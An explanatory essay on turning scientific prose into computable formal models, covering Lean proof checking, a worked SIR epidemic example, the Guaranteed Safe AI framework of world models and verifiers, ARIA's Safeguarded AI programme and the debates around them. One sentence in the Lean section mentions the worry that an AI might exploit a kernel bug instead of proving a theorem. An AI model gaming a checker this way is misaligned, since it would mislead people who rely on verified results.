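# Translating scientific knowledge from natural language into computable formal models

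## What it means to turn scientific prose into a computable model

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of a natural language, such as English, into a formal language, which has exact rules for which expressions are valid and what each one means. Programming languages, symbolic logic and systems of differential equations are all formal in this sense. Scientists publish most of what they know in natural language, with equations, tables and figures set into the text. A computer can store and search such a paper but can't run it the way it can run a formal model. Given the equations for an epidemic and a number for every rate in them, a laptop can compute how many people will be ill on day 40, then repeat the calculation with schools closing on day 10.

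Scientists have long done this translation by hand. The epidemic equations used as the example below go back to William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick in 1927. But hand translation is slow and the literature is enormous, so much published knowledge is never formalized. Researchers who automate the work hope that a machine could check the claims of thousands of papers against one another and combine them into a model that predicts the real-world effects of an action. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on the quality of the translations, which can be judged in several ways.

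### Well-formed, faithful and underspecified

A formal text is well-formed if it passes the formal language's own checks, meaning that it parses, its types agree, or the program runs. It is faithful if it has the same meaning as the prose it came from. A text can be well-formed without being faithful. Suppose a modeller wants infected people to recover at a rate γ but types a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the equation for the number infected reads dI/dt = βSI + γI. Any solver will integrate this equation, but the γI term now adds infected people at the rate it should remove them.

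A text is underspecified if it leaves open choices that a formal model must make, as ordinary English often does. "Donkeys have ears" could mean that every donkey has them or that donkeys typically do. A logician has to pick one meaning before writing a formula, because the logical symbol for "all" allows no exceptions. An underspecified text therefore has several translations that fit the words equally well but may lead to different predictions.

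### A definition, and the hard part of it

Researchers in different fields have worked on this task without always knowing that others were doing the same. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 81 papers and found that the term "autoformalization" was rarely used outside mathematics. Among the papers reviewed for a definition, it appeared in all 32 on mathematics, 8 of the 30 on logic and declarative programming, and none of the 16 on automated planning, even though the planning researchers were also turning English descriptions into formal ones.

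Their definition of formalization has four parts: an informal language, the subset of it that belongs to a domain of interest, a formal language that supports reasoning, and a criterion of semantic equivalence, E. To formalize is to map an expression from that subset to a well-formed and valid formal expression that is equivalent to it under E. Autoformalization is formalization "performed automatically by a computing system".

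E is the source of nearly all the difficulty. A researcher can simply choose the other ingredients, and software can check whether an expression is well-formed. E is supposed to determine whether an English passage and a formal expression mean the same thing, but only the formal expression has an exactly defined meaning. Formal languages are also usually less expressive than English, so translation loses some meaning, and E has to specify which losses matter for the task. Mensfelt and colleagues therefore distinguish E from a validation criterion, V, a check that a computer or a person can carry out but that only approximates E.

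Similarity to an expert's wording can be a rough measure of whether a formal translation is correct. In one experiment, a language model translated a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that no function f on the non-negative integers satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. The experimenters scored translations like this with BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with an expert's version, and read a selection themselves. Changing 1987 to 1988 would barely change the BLEU score but would make the theorem false, since f(n) = n + 994 then satisfies the equation.

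Another check compares final answers. Given "all squares have four sides" and "all four-sided things are shapes", a translation passes if the resulting logic program derives that all squares are shapes. But a translation that garbled the second premise into "all squares are shapes" would also pass. The best check in the survey is for simple two-player games. The evaluators query the translated game for every combination of moves and compare each payoff with the correct one, which for practical purposes settles whether the translation is right. This works because the games are tiny, unlike most scientific papers, and because someone has worked out the correct payoffs in advance. Each new class of games also needs a new checking procedure.

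Mensfelt and colleagues conclude that fully formal, automatic verification of meaning "appears impossible even in principle", because what people intend by natural language is itself informal. This seems right, but the claim covers only fully formal verification. Human experts regularly judge translations without formally proving their judgments correct, and their survey leaves open whether a machine could learn to do the same.

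The framework also allows one input to produce two formal outputs that are *not* equivalent to each other, provided that each is equivalent to the input. Mathematical equivalence rules this out, because two things equivalent to a third must be equivalent to each other. In practice, E is therefore closer to a test of compatibility, as it has to be for underspecified prose. Passing the test shows that a model is one acceptable reading of the input, but not how many other readings there were.

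### What a machine can do with each target language

The target language determines what a computer can do with the result. According to Mensfelt and colleagues, the language must be able to express everything relevant in the source and support the desired kind of reasoning without requiring too much computation. These requirements conflict because more expressive languages are generally harder to reason in. The researchers' survey covers logic, proof assistants, planning and knowledge representation. Natural scientists would add languages that describe change over time and languages that handle uncertainty.

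| Target language | What a person or program writes | What a machine can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (first-order logic, Prolog, the ontology language OWL) | Facts and general rules | Derive consequences, answer queries, look for contradictions |
| Proof assistants (Lean, Isabelle, Rocq) | Definitions, theorems and proofs | Check every step of every proof |
| Differential equations | The rate at which each quantity changes | Compute the quantities over time; fit the rates to data |
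| Rule-based models (Kappa, BioNetGen) | Local rules, such as which proteins bind and when | Generate the network of reactions and simulate it |
| Planning languages (PDDL) | Actions with their preconditions and effects, a starting state and a goal | Search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal |
| Probabilistic programs (Stan, Pyro) | A random process with some unknown quantities | Simulate outcomes; infer the unknowns from data |

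The word "well-formed" implies much more in some rows than in others. A proof assistant rejects any proof with a gap, so acceptance is informative. A differential equation solver rejects almost nothing, because it will produce a curve whenever it can evaluate the right-hand side.

### Language models, agents and proof assistants

A language model is a neural network, trained on text, that can write prose, code and formal statements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists translation between natural and formal languages among the scientific tasks these models do. Language models have largely replaced older parsing methods, which tied each system to one domain and one target language. They are more flexible, but they can produce a wrong equation as fluently as a right one.

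An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a code runner or a proof checker. King describes such systems as breaking a goal into subtasks, running software, inspecting the results, finding errors and changing the plan. The loop helps an agent produce well-formed output because the agent can use each error message in its next attempt. It does much less to keep the output faithful to the source text, since a solver returns no error message when the agent misreads a paragraph.

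A proof assistant is software that lets people or programs write formal definitions and proofs and checks every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Most recent work uses Lean. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct. The post adds that nobody now needs to write Lean by hand, because AI can generate it.

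Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, as the main reason for choosing Lean over its rivals. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in it, many of them generated automatically. A translator can reuse these definitions. For example, a theorem about prime numbers can use Mathlib's definition of a prime, which many people have already read and relied on.

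Lean users have to trust the kernel, a program with only the code needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. Everything else, including the AI that found the proof, can be complicated or buggy, because it must ultimately produce a complete proof in the kernel's simple language. *What is the kernel?* explains that the kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own version and use it to recheck an exported proof. Breitner (2026) counts 36 such checkers in *Riemann con leche*. The need for them became more urgent in 2026, when AI models got good at finding bugs in the kernel and some users began to wonder whether an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem.

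On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds: the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Software could check everything except whether the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to read all 17 million lines. To confirm the statement, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted it in Mathlib.

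"Checked in Lean" can mislead when nobody has compared the Lean statement with the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, some with Lean code attached. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on social media, reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one of these papers the main result is a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code proves a corollary from section 5. The corollary may well be correct, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled would think Lean had checked the main result.

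### One sentence, worked through

Take this sentence: "Infected people pass the disease to susceptible people they meet and recover after about ten days." Almost anyone trained in epidemiology would translate it into the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infectious and R who have recovered:

```
dS/dt = −βSI/N
dI/dt =  βSI/N − γI
dR/dt =  γI
```

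Here γ is the recovery rate, and ten days gives γ = 0.1 per day. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The sentence doesn't include a value for β, so a translator has to find one elsewhere or make one up. This example sets β = 0.3.

The model now gives predictions. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, derives the two standard ones, the basic reproduction number and the initial growth rate. The basic reproduction number R0, the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population, is β/γ = 3. When S is nearly N, the middle equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I, so infections initially grow at 0.20 per day and double every 3.5 days (ln 2 / 0.20). In a town of 1,000 with a handful of initial cases, solving the equations gives a peak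 of about 300 people infectious at once and about 940 infected by the end.

All of this is well-formed and a fair reading of the sentence, but it relies on assumptions that aren't in the sentence: recovered people stay immune, people become infectious as soon as they catch the disease, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Two more assumptions are easy to miss, though simple to quantify.

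The phrase "people they meet" doesn't specify whether a person in a bigger town meets more people. In the equations above, each person has a fixed number of contacts regardless of town size, which is why SI is divided by N. If contacts instead grow in proportion to the population, the term is bSI, with no division. In a town of 1,000, the two models are identical when b = 0.3/1,000 = 0.0003, so no data from that town could distinguish them.

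If the town doubles to 2,000 people, R0 stays at 3 with fixed contacts. With contacts that grow with population, each case infects 0.0003 × 2,000 = 0.6 people per day and R0 doubles to 6. Stopping the disease by vaccination requires immunising a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of the town, which is 67% on the fixed-contact reading and 83% on the other. If contacts grow with population, R0 also falls below 1 in any village of fewer than about 333 people, so no epidemic can start there, whereas with fixed contacts village size makes no difference.

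Even a translator who knows the subject can't easily pick the right form. Ferrari, Perkins and colleagues (2011), in *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling*, note that epidemiologists typically expect diseases that pass directly from person to person to follow the growing-contacts form. Measles passes directly, yet estimates across populations of very different sizes put its R0 at roughly the same value, as the fixed-contacts form would predict. Within a single population, measles behaves more as the growing-contacts form predicts. To reconcile these findings, they drop the assumption that everyone mixes with everyone and model the network of contacts instead, which is a third translation of "people they meet".

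The other decision is how much recovery times vary around "about ten days". A constant recovery rate of 0.1 per day gives an exponential distribution with a mean of ten days, so roughly 10% of patients recover within the first day and 14% are still infectious after twenty. Wearing, Rohani and Keeling (2005), in *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases*, call this unrealistic for most infections and note that modellers use it for mathematical convenience. At the opposite extreme, a model can assume that everybody recovers after exactly ten days.

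R0 is 3 either way, because each case spends ten days on average infecting 0.3 people per day. What changes is *when* those infections happen. With an exact period they fall evenly over days zero to ten, so the average one comes five days after the infector caught the disease. With the exponential spread a few patients go on infecting people for weeks, and the average delay is ten days. Shorter delays mean faster growth. Ma's general formula links R0 to the growth rate λ through the distribution of these delays, and for an exact ten-day period it becomes

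```
R0 = 10λ / (1 − e^(−10λ))
```

Setting R0 = 3 and solving numerically gives λ ≈ 0.28 per day, compared with 0.20 before. The doubling time falls from 3.5 days to 2.5. After ten days, cases have multiplied by about 17, compared with about 7 under the standard equations.

For the town of 2,000, the two decisions together give four models:

| | Recovery after ten days on average, exponential spread | Recovery after exactly ten days |
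|---|---|---|
| Contacts per person fixed | R0 = 3, doubling every 3.5 days | R0 = 3, doubling every 2.5 days |
| Contacts grow with population | R0 = 6, doubling every 1.4 days | R0 = 6, doubling every 1.2 days |

All four combinations fit the original sentence, and the fastest outbreak doubles about three times as quickly as the slowest. Careful modellers sometimes analyse every combination instead of choosing one, as *Detecting Emerging Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Virus in Human Households* does with these same four. An automatic translator that returns a single model has chosen one combination, usually without indicating that there were others.

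The example also shows why E depends on the use. In these models, the share of the town that eventually catches the disease depends only on R0, so at R0 = 3 it is about 94% whether recovery takes exactly ten days or ten days on average. Someone who wants only the total number of infections can treat the two translations as equivalent, but a hospital manager planning next week's beds can't.

### Three questions for the evidence

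Any claim that a system has turned a paper into a working model raises the separate questions of whether the output runs, whether it matches the text, and whether it matches the world. A computer can check whether the output runs without human help, which is probably why success rates for running are so easy to find. Checking the output against the text takes a competent reader or a substitute for one, and the substitutes have the weaknesses described above. Checking it against the world takes data from outside the paper.

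A formal model's faithfulness to its source paper and its predictive accuracy are weak evidence of each other. If the paper is mistaken, even a perfectly faithful translation will be mistaken too. A bad translation might also predict quite well. For example, a language model trained on many epidemiology textbooks could write down the standard SIR equations regardless of what the paper proposed, and those equations might still fit the epidemic.

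Even a good fit to data may not determine which model to use. Wearing and colleagues fitted two models to an influenza outbreak among 763 people at an English boarding school. One was the SIR model, and the other added a delay between catching the disease and becoming infectious and used a more realistic distribution of durations. The fitted curves look much alike, but the estimated R0 is 3.74 with the SIR model and 35.9 with the other. Wearing and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the small size of the school. By the vaccination formula above, the first estimate would require immunising 73% of the pupils and the second 97%.

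## What a world model would require of the translation

A world model predicts what would happen in the world if someone took a given action. The most developed account of what such a model needs before people can rely on it comes from AI safety research. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that makers of powerful AI systems should have to give numerical safety guarantees, much as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. A guarantee about effects on the world needs a mathematical description of the world, and they suggest language models as one way to write it. A translator would therefore have to produce a description that meets their requirements.

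### World model, specification and verifier

Besides the AI system, the framework has three parts. The world model describes how the system's actions change the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier is software that proves that the system's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model, or at least quantifies how likely this is.

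Formally, a world model m takes the current state of the world, s, and an action, a:

```
m(s, a) = a set of probability distributions over (next observation, next state)
```

A single distribution would cover ordinary uncertainty, like that of a coin toss, but a set of distributions can also represent Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds. The specification assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model, and the verifier computes or bounds that score.

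The epidemic in the town of 2,000 shows why the set matters. Suppose an AI system proposes vaccinating 70% of the town with a vaccine that always works, and the specification is that no epidemic can take off. If the world model contains only the fixed-contacts equations, R0 is 3, the threshold is 67%, and the verifier correctly proves that the plan meets the specification. But if contacts really grow with population, R0 is 6, the threshold is 83%, and the disease spreads to about 440 of the 600 unvaccinated people. Had the world model included both readings of "people they meet", the verifier would have checked the plan against each and rejected it.

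### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give if they worked. The right-hand column below applies each level to the epidemic.

| Level | World model | What it could look like for an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the AI system and its training data | A system trained on past outbreaks that recommends closing schools |
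| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that generates plausible case curves |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to specific human-made models | A generator that gives the published SIR variants a reasonable share of its probability |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-written, that human experts have fully audited | The four models from the previous section, with an epidemiologist's approval of every term |
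| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics | Transmission rates that someone has derived from molecules upwards |
| 5 | None; the proof covers every possible world | A plan that provably works whatever diseases do |

Dalrymple and colleagues place a world model that language models write as a probabilistic program at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how much of it people have audited. Level 3 is the realistic target for scientific prose, but it requires experts to audit the whole model. For a model assembled from a thousand papers, they would have to check the equations from every paper. Translated literature would also be useful at Level 2, where it could supply the human-made models used to test the world model.

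The top of the scale is less clear. Dalrymple and colleagues say that building a world model by hand would reach Level 4 or 5, and they cite epidemic simulators as models that scientists build this way. But nobody has derived an epidemic simulator from physics, so a carefully checked one is at Level 3 by their definitions, the same level as an audited machine translation.

### Sound abstraction

Level 4 depends on the idea of a sound abstraction, a simplified model that leaves out detail but never rules out something that can really happen. Dalrymple and colleagues define it in a footnote. Let X be the detailed states of the world and f the real dynamics, which give a probability distribution over tomorrow's detailed state for each state today. Let A be the simplified states, with their own dynamics g, and let a be the relation that matches each detailed state to the simplified states that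 describe it. The abstraction is sound if

```
f # a  ⪯  a # g
```

where # means "followed by" and ⪯ means roughly "is covered by". On the left, the world moves one step and somebody then describes the result in simplified terms. On the right, somebody describes the world first and the simplified model then moves one step. The model has to allow for everything on the left, though it may allow for more.

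In an example that ignores chance, the detailed state is the exact health of each person in a town of 1,000, and the simplified state is a range for the number infectious. The simplified dynamics let this number fall by at most 20% a day and rise by at most 50%, so if 10 to 20 people are infectious today, the model predicts 8 to 30 tomorrow. The model is sound if no real town that starts within the first range can end up outside the second. If one could have 35 infectious people tomorrow, the model is unsound, however well it does on average.

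A model that is sound for one day is also sound for ten, but its predicted range widens. After ten days the lower end is 10 × 0.8^10, or about 1, and the upper end is 20 × 1.5^10, or about 1,150, which is more people than the town has. The model then predicts that between one person and the whole town is infectious, which is true but too wide a range for a hospital manager to use. From the same starting range, the SIR equations predict roughly 65 to 115, which is far more useful but isn't guaranteed to contain the true number.

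### How errors accumulate

Few models of anything interesting will be provably sound, so the strength of a guarantee depends on how often the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier has proved that a plan meets its specification over n steps of the model, then the plan meets it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. An error rate of one in a thousand sounds good, but over 1,000 steps the bound is

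```
(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37
```

This is a minimum, because a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily lead to harm. But raising that minimum to 99% over the same 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001.

The framework doesn't supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it. Showing with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 test steps without an error, and showing that it is below 0.00001 takes about 300,000. The tests also have to resemble the situations in which people will use the model. ε has to be the chance of an error at a step given that the model has been right so far. If it were only each step's overall chance of error, a model could be certain to fail at exactly one of 1,000 steps, equally likely to be any of them, and still have an error rate of 0.001 at every step.

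Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but a hundred stretches of ten steps give the same 0.37 as one stretch of a thousand. The gain in safety has to come between stretches, when someone may notice that the model has gone wrong and stop the deployment.

Unlike errors that arise independently at each step, a translation error is made once and affects the whole simulation. A model with a plus sign where the minus should be is wrong on every day of the epidemic. If there is a 5% chance that the translator misread the paper, that chance therefore enters the calculation once. Over 100 steps with ε = 0.001, the guarantee falls from 0.90 to 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. That is tolerable for one paper. But even before per-step errors are counted, a model that depends on 20 separately translated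 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, has only a 36% chance of containing no mistranslation.

### Six requirements

Several requirements for a translation follow more or less directly from the framework. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. They also want it to represent the domain in which each part applies and the uncertainty about each part, and they want people to be able to audit it.

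They also propose building large models out of smaller ones, the way physicists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms, which requires the parts to fit together. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) derive a similar requirement from the philosophy of science. They define a mechanism as a set of entities together with the activities that change them, and argue that scientists explain new observations mainly by recombining mechanisms they already have. A model can support this kind of explanation only if it can be taken apart.

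Dalrymple and colleagues care whether the model matches the world, so they do not require it to be faithful to a text. A model built from the literature does need to be faithful, because the experiments in a paper are evidence for that paper's claims and support the model only to the extent that it contains the same claims.

| Requirement | What it asks of a translated model | A failure in the epidemic example |
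|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | It makes the claims that the source makes | Recovery adds infected people instead of removing them |
| Enough detail | Its variables can express the questions people will ask | A hospital needs the number of severe cases, and the model has only "infectious" |
| Stated limits of validity | It carries the conditions under which it holds | Someone applies a contact rate from a town of 1,000 to a city |
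| Represented uncertainty | Open choices and unknown values appear as ranges, distributions or alternative models | The translator returns one of the four models and doesn't mention the others |
| Composition | Parts from different sources use the same quantities in the same units | A β of 0.3 goes into the equation that doesn't divide by N, and each case in a town of 1,000 infects 300 people a day |
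| Auditability | An expert can read each part and trace it to its source | β = 0.3 appears with no record of where it came from |

A model can meet all six requirements and still make inaccurate predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues expect ensuring accuracy to be one of the main difficulties with models written by language models. The requirements also trade off against one another. Adding detail makes a model harder to audit, and representing uncertainty honestly can make its predictions too wide to answer any question.

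### ARIA's attempt to build it

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme has £59m, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA at first aimed to demonstrate an AI system that would beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field, such as balancing electricity grids or optimising clinical trials. It planned to give £18m to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning this would require.

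ARIA cancelled that part in late 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities that the £18m was meant to buy now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and Dalrymple thought the competition would probably end with no winner.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18m has gone to tooling instead. Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. AI is progressing quickly, and governments look less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should act only through a verifying gatekeeper. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the system to be modelled is mostly software.

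Three parts of the new thesis bear on translation. One is an attempt to solve the general problem of composing models. Scientists and engineers already use many modelling languages, including differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving between places), and Ammann argues that committing to any one of them would limit what people could model. The programme is looking for a single mathematical substrate in which people can express and combine all of these languages and represent both ordinary and Knightian uncertainty. It hopes to build this substrate with category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them. Ammann compares the substrate to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis for SQL databases. ARIA lists 22 projects working on the theory.

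A substrate like this could stop somebody from putting a β into the wrong equation, provided the translator had recorded which kind of β it was. If the translator misread the paper, the substrate would not detect the mistake and would combine it with everything else.

The thesis also covers auditing. Ammann writes that once machines find and check the proofs, people mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In the vaccination example, a town's planners would have benefited greatly from a tool showing that the two readings agree for 1,000 people and disagree for 2,000.

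The ambition is lower for scientific models. Ammann names epidemiology, ecology, climate and macroeconomics as fields where the evidence is mixed and the causal structure uncertain, and suggests they may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". Software can check whether models are consistent without determining which is correct. For example, it can flag a conflict if one model has patients recovering in five days and another has the same patients recovering in ten. This would help anyone combining hundreds of papers.

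Consistency is also a much weaker guarantee than the one the programme set out to provide. The fixed-contacts and growing-contacts models are each internally consistent, and both are consistent with any data from the town of 1,000. A translator that turned every epidemic paper into the textbook SIR model would produce a consistent library even if some of the papers described different models. Checking for consistency works best when errors are independent, but a single language model translating everything is likely to repeat its mistakes.

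Some of the programme's models don't come from the literature, and much of what a modeller needs may never have been published. ARIA reports that one team built its library of pharmaceutical supply-chain models after interviewing more than 80 people who work in the industry.

### Is the world too complex to model?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes the best-known case against the whole enterprise. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has ever proved how a physical machine will behave in the open world. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which ruled out certain bugs but did not guarantee that the landing would succeed. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

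Biology looks even harder to simulate. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's initial state, and when researchers at Google mapped one millionth of a human brain, the data came to 1.4 petabytes.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection and gave three replies. The first is that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* develops this reply. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without being exact or having complete data on the starting conditions.

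This argument is logically correct, and it shows that a guarantee about human health doesn't require simulating every cell. But the resulting ranges may be too wide to be useful. In the epidemic example, the range grew from "10 to 20" to "anyone and everyone" in ten days. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing researcher, writes in a comment under Ammann's reply that it is "risible" to call non-vacuous sound approximations feasible. That goes too far for engineered systems, since engineers do verify aircraft controllers against models of a known environment. Ammann's own example, a table-tennis robot, doesn't refute the claim for messier systems. Google DeepMind trained the robot in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and it beats most human players. The simulation is a good approximation, but as Ammann notes, it has no certified error bound,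 so nobody has shown it to be sound.

The argument over DNA is the most instructive because both sides are specific. Dickson takes the framework to require simulating a virus in a human body over several years. A comment under Dickson's post calls this a straw man, since Dalrymple and colleagues propose synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. But they also describe a system that would decide whether the risk of any given sequence falls below a set bound, so Dickson's reading isn't unfair. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, offers a simpler design in a comment under Ammann's reply: a biosafety board approves a list of sequences, and the machine provably makes nothing else. This would probably work, but it doesn't model biology at all, so it can't show that anyone is able to model biology.

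Ammann's answer does model biology. Ammann suggests that to guarantee a virus can't infect people, it is enough to pair each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether the pair could let the virus in. The test would wrongly block some gene therapies, which is acceptable for an overapproximation. Ammann admits that the test is beyond current capabilities. It also depends on the premise that a sequence which can't get into a cell this way is harmless, but Dickson had already pointed out that someone could insert the sequence into human DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. So the soundness of the formal model depends on a general claim about biology, the kind found in papers, written in English and with exceptions.

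Dalrymple and colleagues reply, second, that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be operating in a world that can be modelled well enough, so if AI is that dangerous, adequate world models are possible. This seems to me the weakest of their three replies. A planner needs only one route that works, so its model can leave out much of what a guarantee would have to cover. A system can also predict well without containing anything an expert could audit. Posner and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately, but the researchers who probed them found no Newtonian mechanics inside. Such a network is a Level 1 model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede elsewhere that for human behaviour there may be a basic trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

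Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it may be the best reason to formalize scientific knowledge, since an equation shows the choice between SI and SI/N, which the sentence leaves out. But making an assumption explicit doesn't make it more likely to be correct. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds complains that the framework hasn't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

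Ammann concedes a good deal in the reply, saying that the approach suits well-understood subjects that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated, fairly, that advocates speak of closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether the plan is feasible, and of general AI risk when discussing whether it matters. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring a system at run time would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Ammann is right to disagree, because the guarantee holds relative to a model, and monitoring is how people find out that the model has stopped fitting.

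The concession matters especially for scientific literature. Engineers already have equations for a power grid, whereas a machine reader of papers would help most in fields such as cell biology and ecology. The science in these fields is often less settled, and they are close to the fields for which the 2026 thesis proposes to check only consistency.

Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs but would not help much with modelling until it was superintelligent. The prediction about proofs has held up very well. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that success at automatically verifying programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year, and that AI asked to write formally verified code succeeded 82% of the time in the language Dafny, though only 27% in Lean. All of this is progress on the verifier, in domains where the formal object is the whole subject matter, so it is little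 evidence either way on whether AI can write a formal description of what a cell does.

### Leaving the knowledge in English

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the framework, has since proposed a plan that would avoid most of the translation. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he describes a "scientist AI" that predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Its variables are sentences, and a neural network estimates the probability that a statement Y is true, given some context X and all the available data. The variables don't have to be listed in advance, because any property of the world that someone can put into words is a variable.

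The training data goes through what Bengio calls a truthification pipeline. If a statement is certain, such as a proved theorem, the pipeline records it as true. It records any other statement, including a claim in a scientific paper, as something that someone wrote. So "infected people recover after about ten days" becomes "someone wrote that infected people recover after about ten days", which is true even if the claim is false. The network then learns to explain why people write what they do, and one possible explanation is that the claim is correct. Users later ask about the claim itself, in the form used for statements recorded as true, to get the network's estimate of what is true rather than an imitation of what a person would say.

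A prediction such as "closing the schools will keep the peak below 200" is not yet true or false, so it has to be restated as a claim that the data can settle, such as "the probability that closing the schools will keep the peak below 200 is between 0.6 and 0.7". Bengio argues that with enough data and computing power, a system that judges such claims can be trusted whenever it is confident. It may still answer "unknown" to questions it could have worked out, in which case a cautious user would not act. His argument concerns the limit of data and computing power, and it gives no way to measure how far a particular network is from that limit.

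The plan meets some of the six requirements very well. Faithfulness takes almost no work because the record keeps the author's words, the record can be as detailed as English allows, and every answer comes with a probability. Composition is harder. The SIR equations tie the peak, the growth rate and the final size together, so changing β changes all three consistently, whereas a network that estimates the probabilities of millions of sentences separately has to learn to keep its answers coherent. Auditability is harder still, because an epidemiologist who doubts a figure of 0.65 has no β to look up. The network can give reasons in English, but the epidemiologist would also need grounds for thinking that the number came from those reasons.

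Staying in English does not remove underspecification either. To put a probability on "each infected person infects more people in a bigger town", the network must use some interpretation of what counts as infecting, which towns are meant and over what period, and nobody can see which interpretation it uses. When asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said the meaning of these sentence-variables might drift during training, and proposed tests that compare it with the meaning an ordinary language model would give them. Those tests could detect drift in the network alone, but not a misreading that both models share.

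## Programme evaluations: reading the literature and assembling mechanisms

Several funders have paid for the translation that Bengio's plan would avoid, and some also paid for independent marking of the results. In Project Halo, which Paul Allen's company Vulcan started in 2002, people did the translation. Three teams, mostly specialists in formal knowledge representation, had four months to encode about 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. Their systems were then tested on 100 unseen questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry exam, which American school students take for university credit. The specialists also translated the exam questions into logic, so the test did not require the systems to process English.

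Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues (2010), in *Project Halo Update*, put the scores between 30% and 50%. UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, an account by members of the top-scoring team, equates their result to an AP grade of 3 out of 5, high enough for credit at some good universities. The encoding cost each team about $10,000 per page, which would come to $10 million for a 1,000-page textbook.

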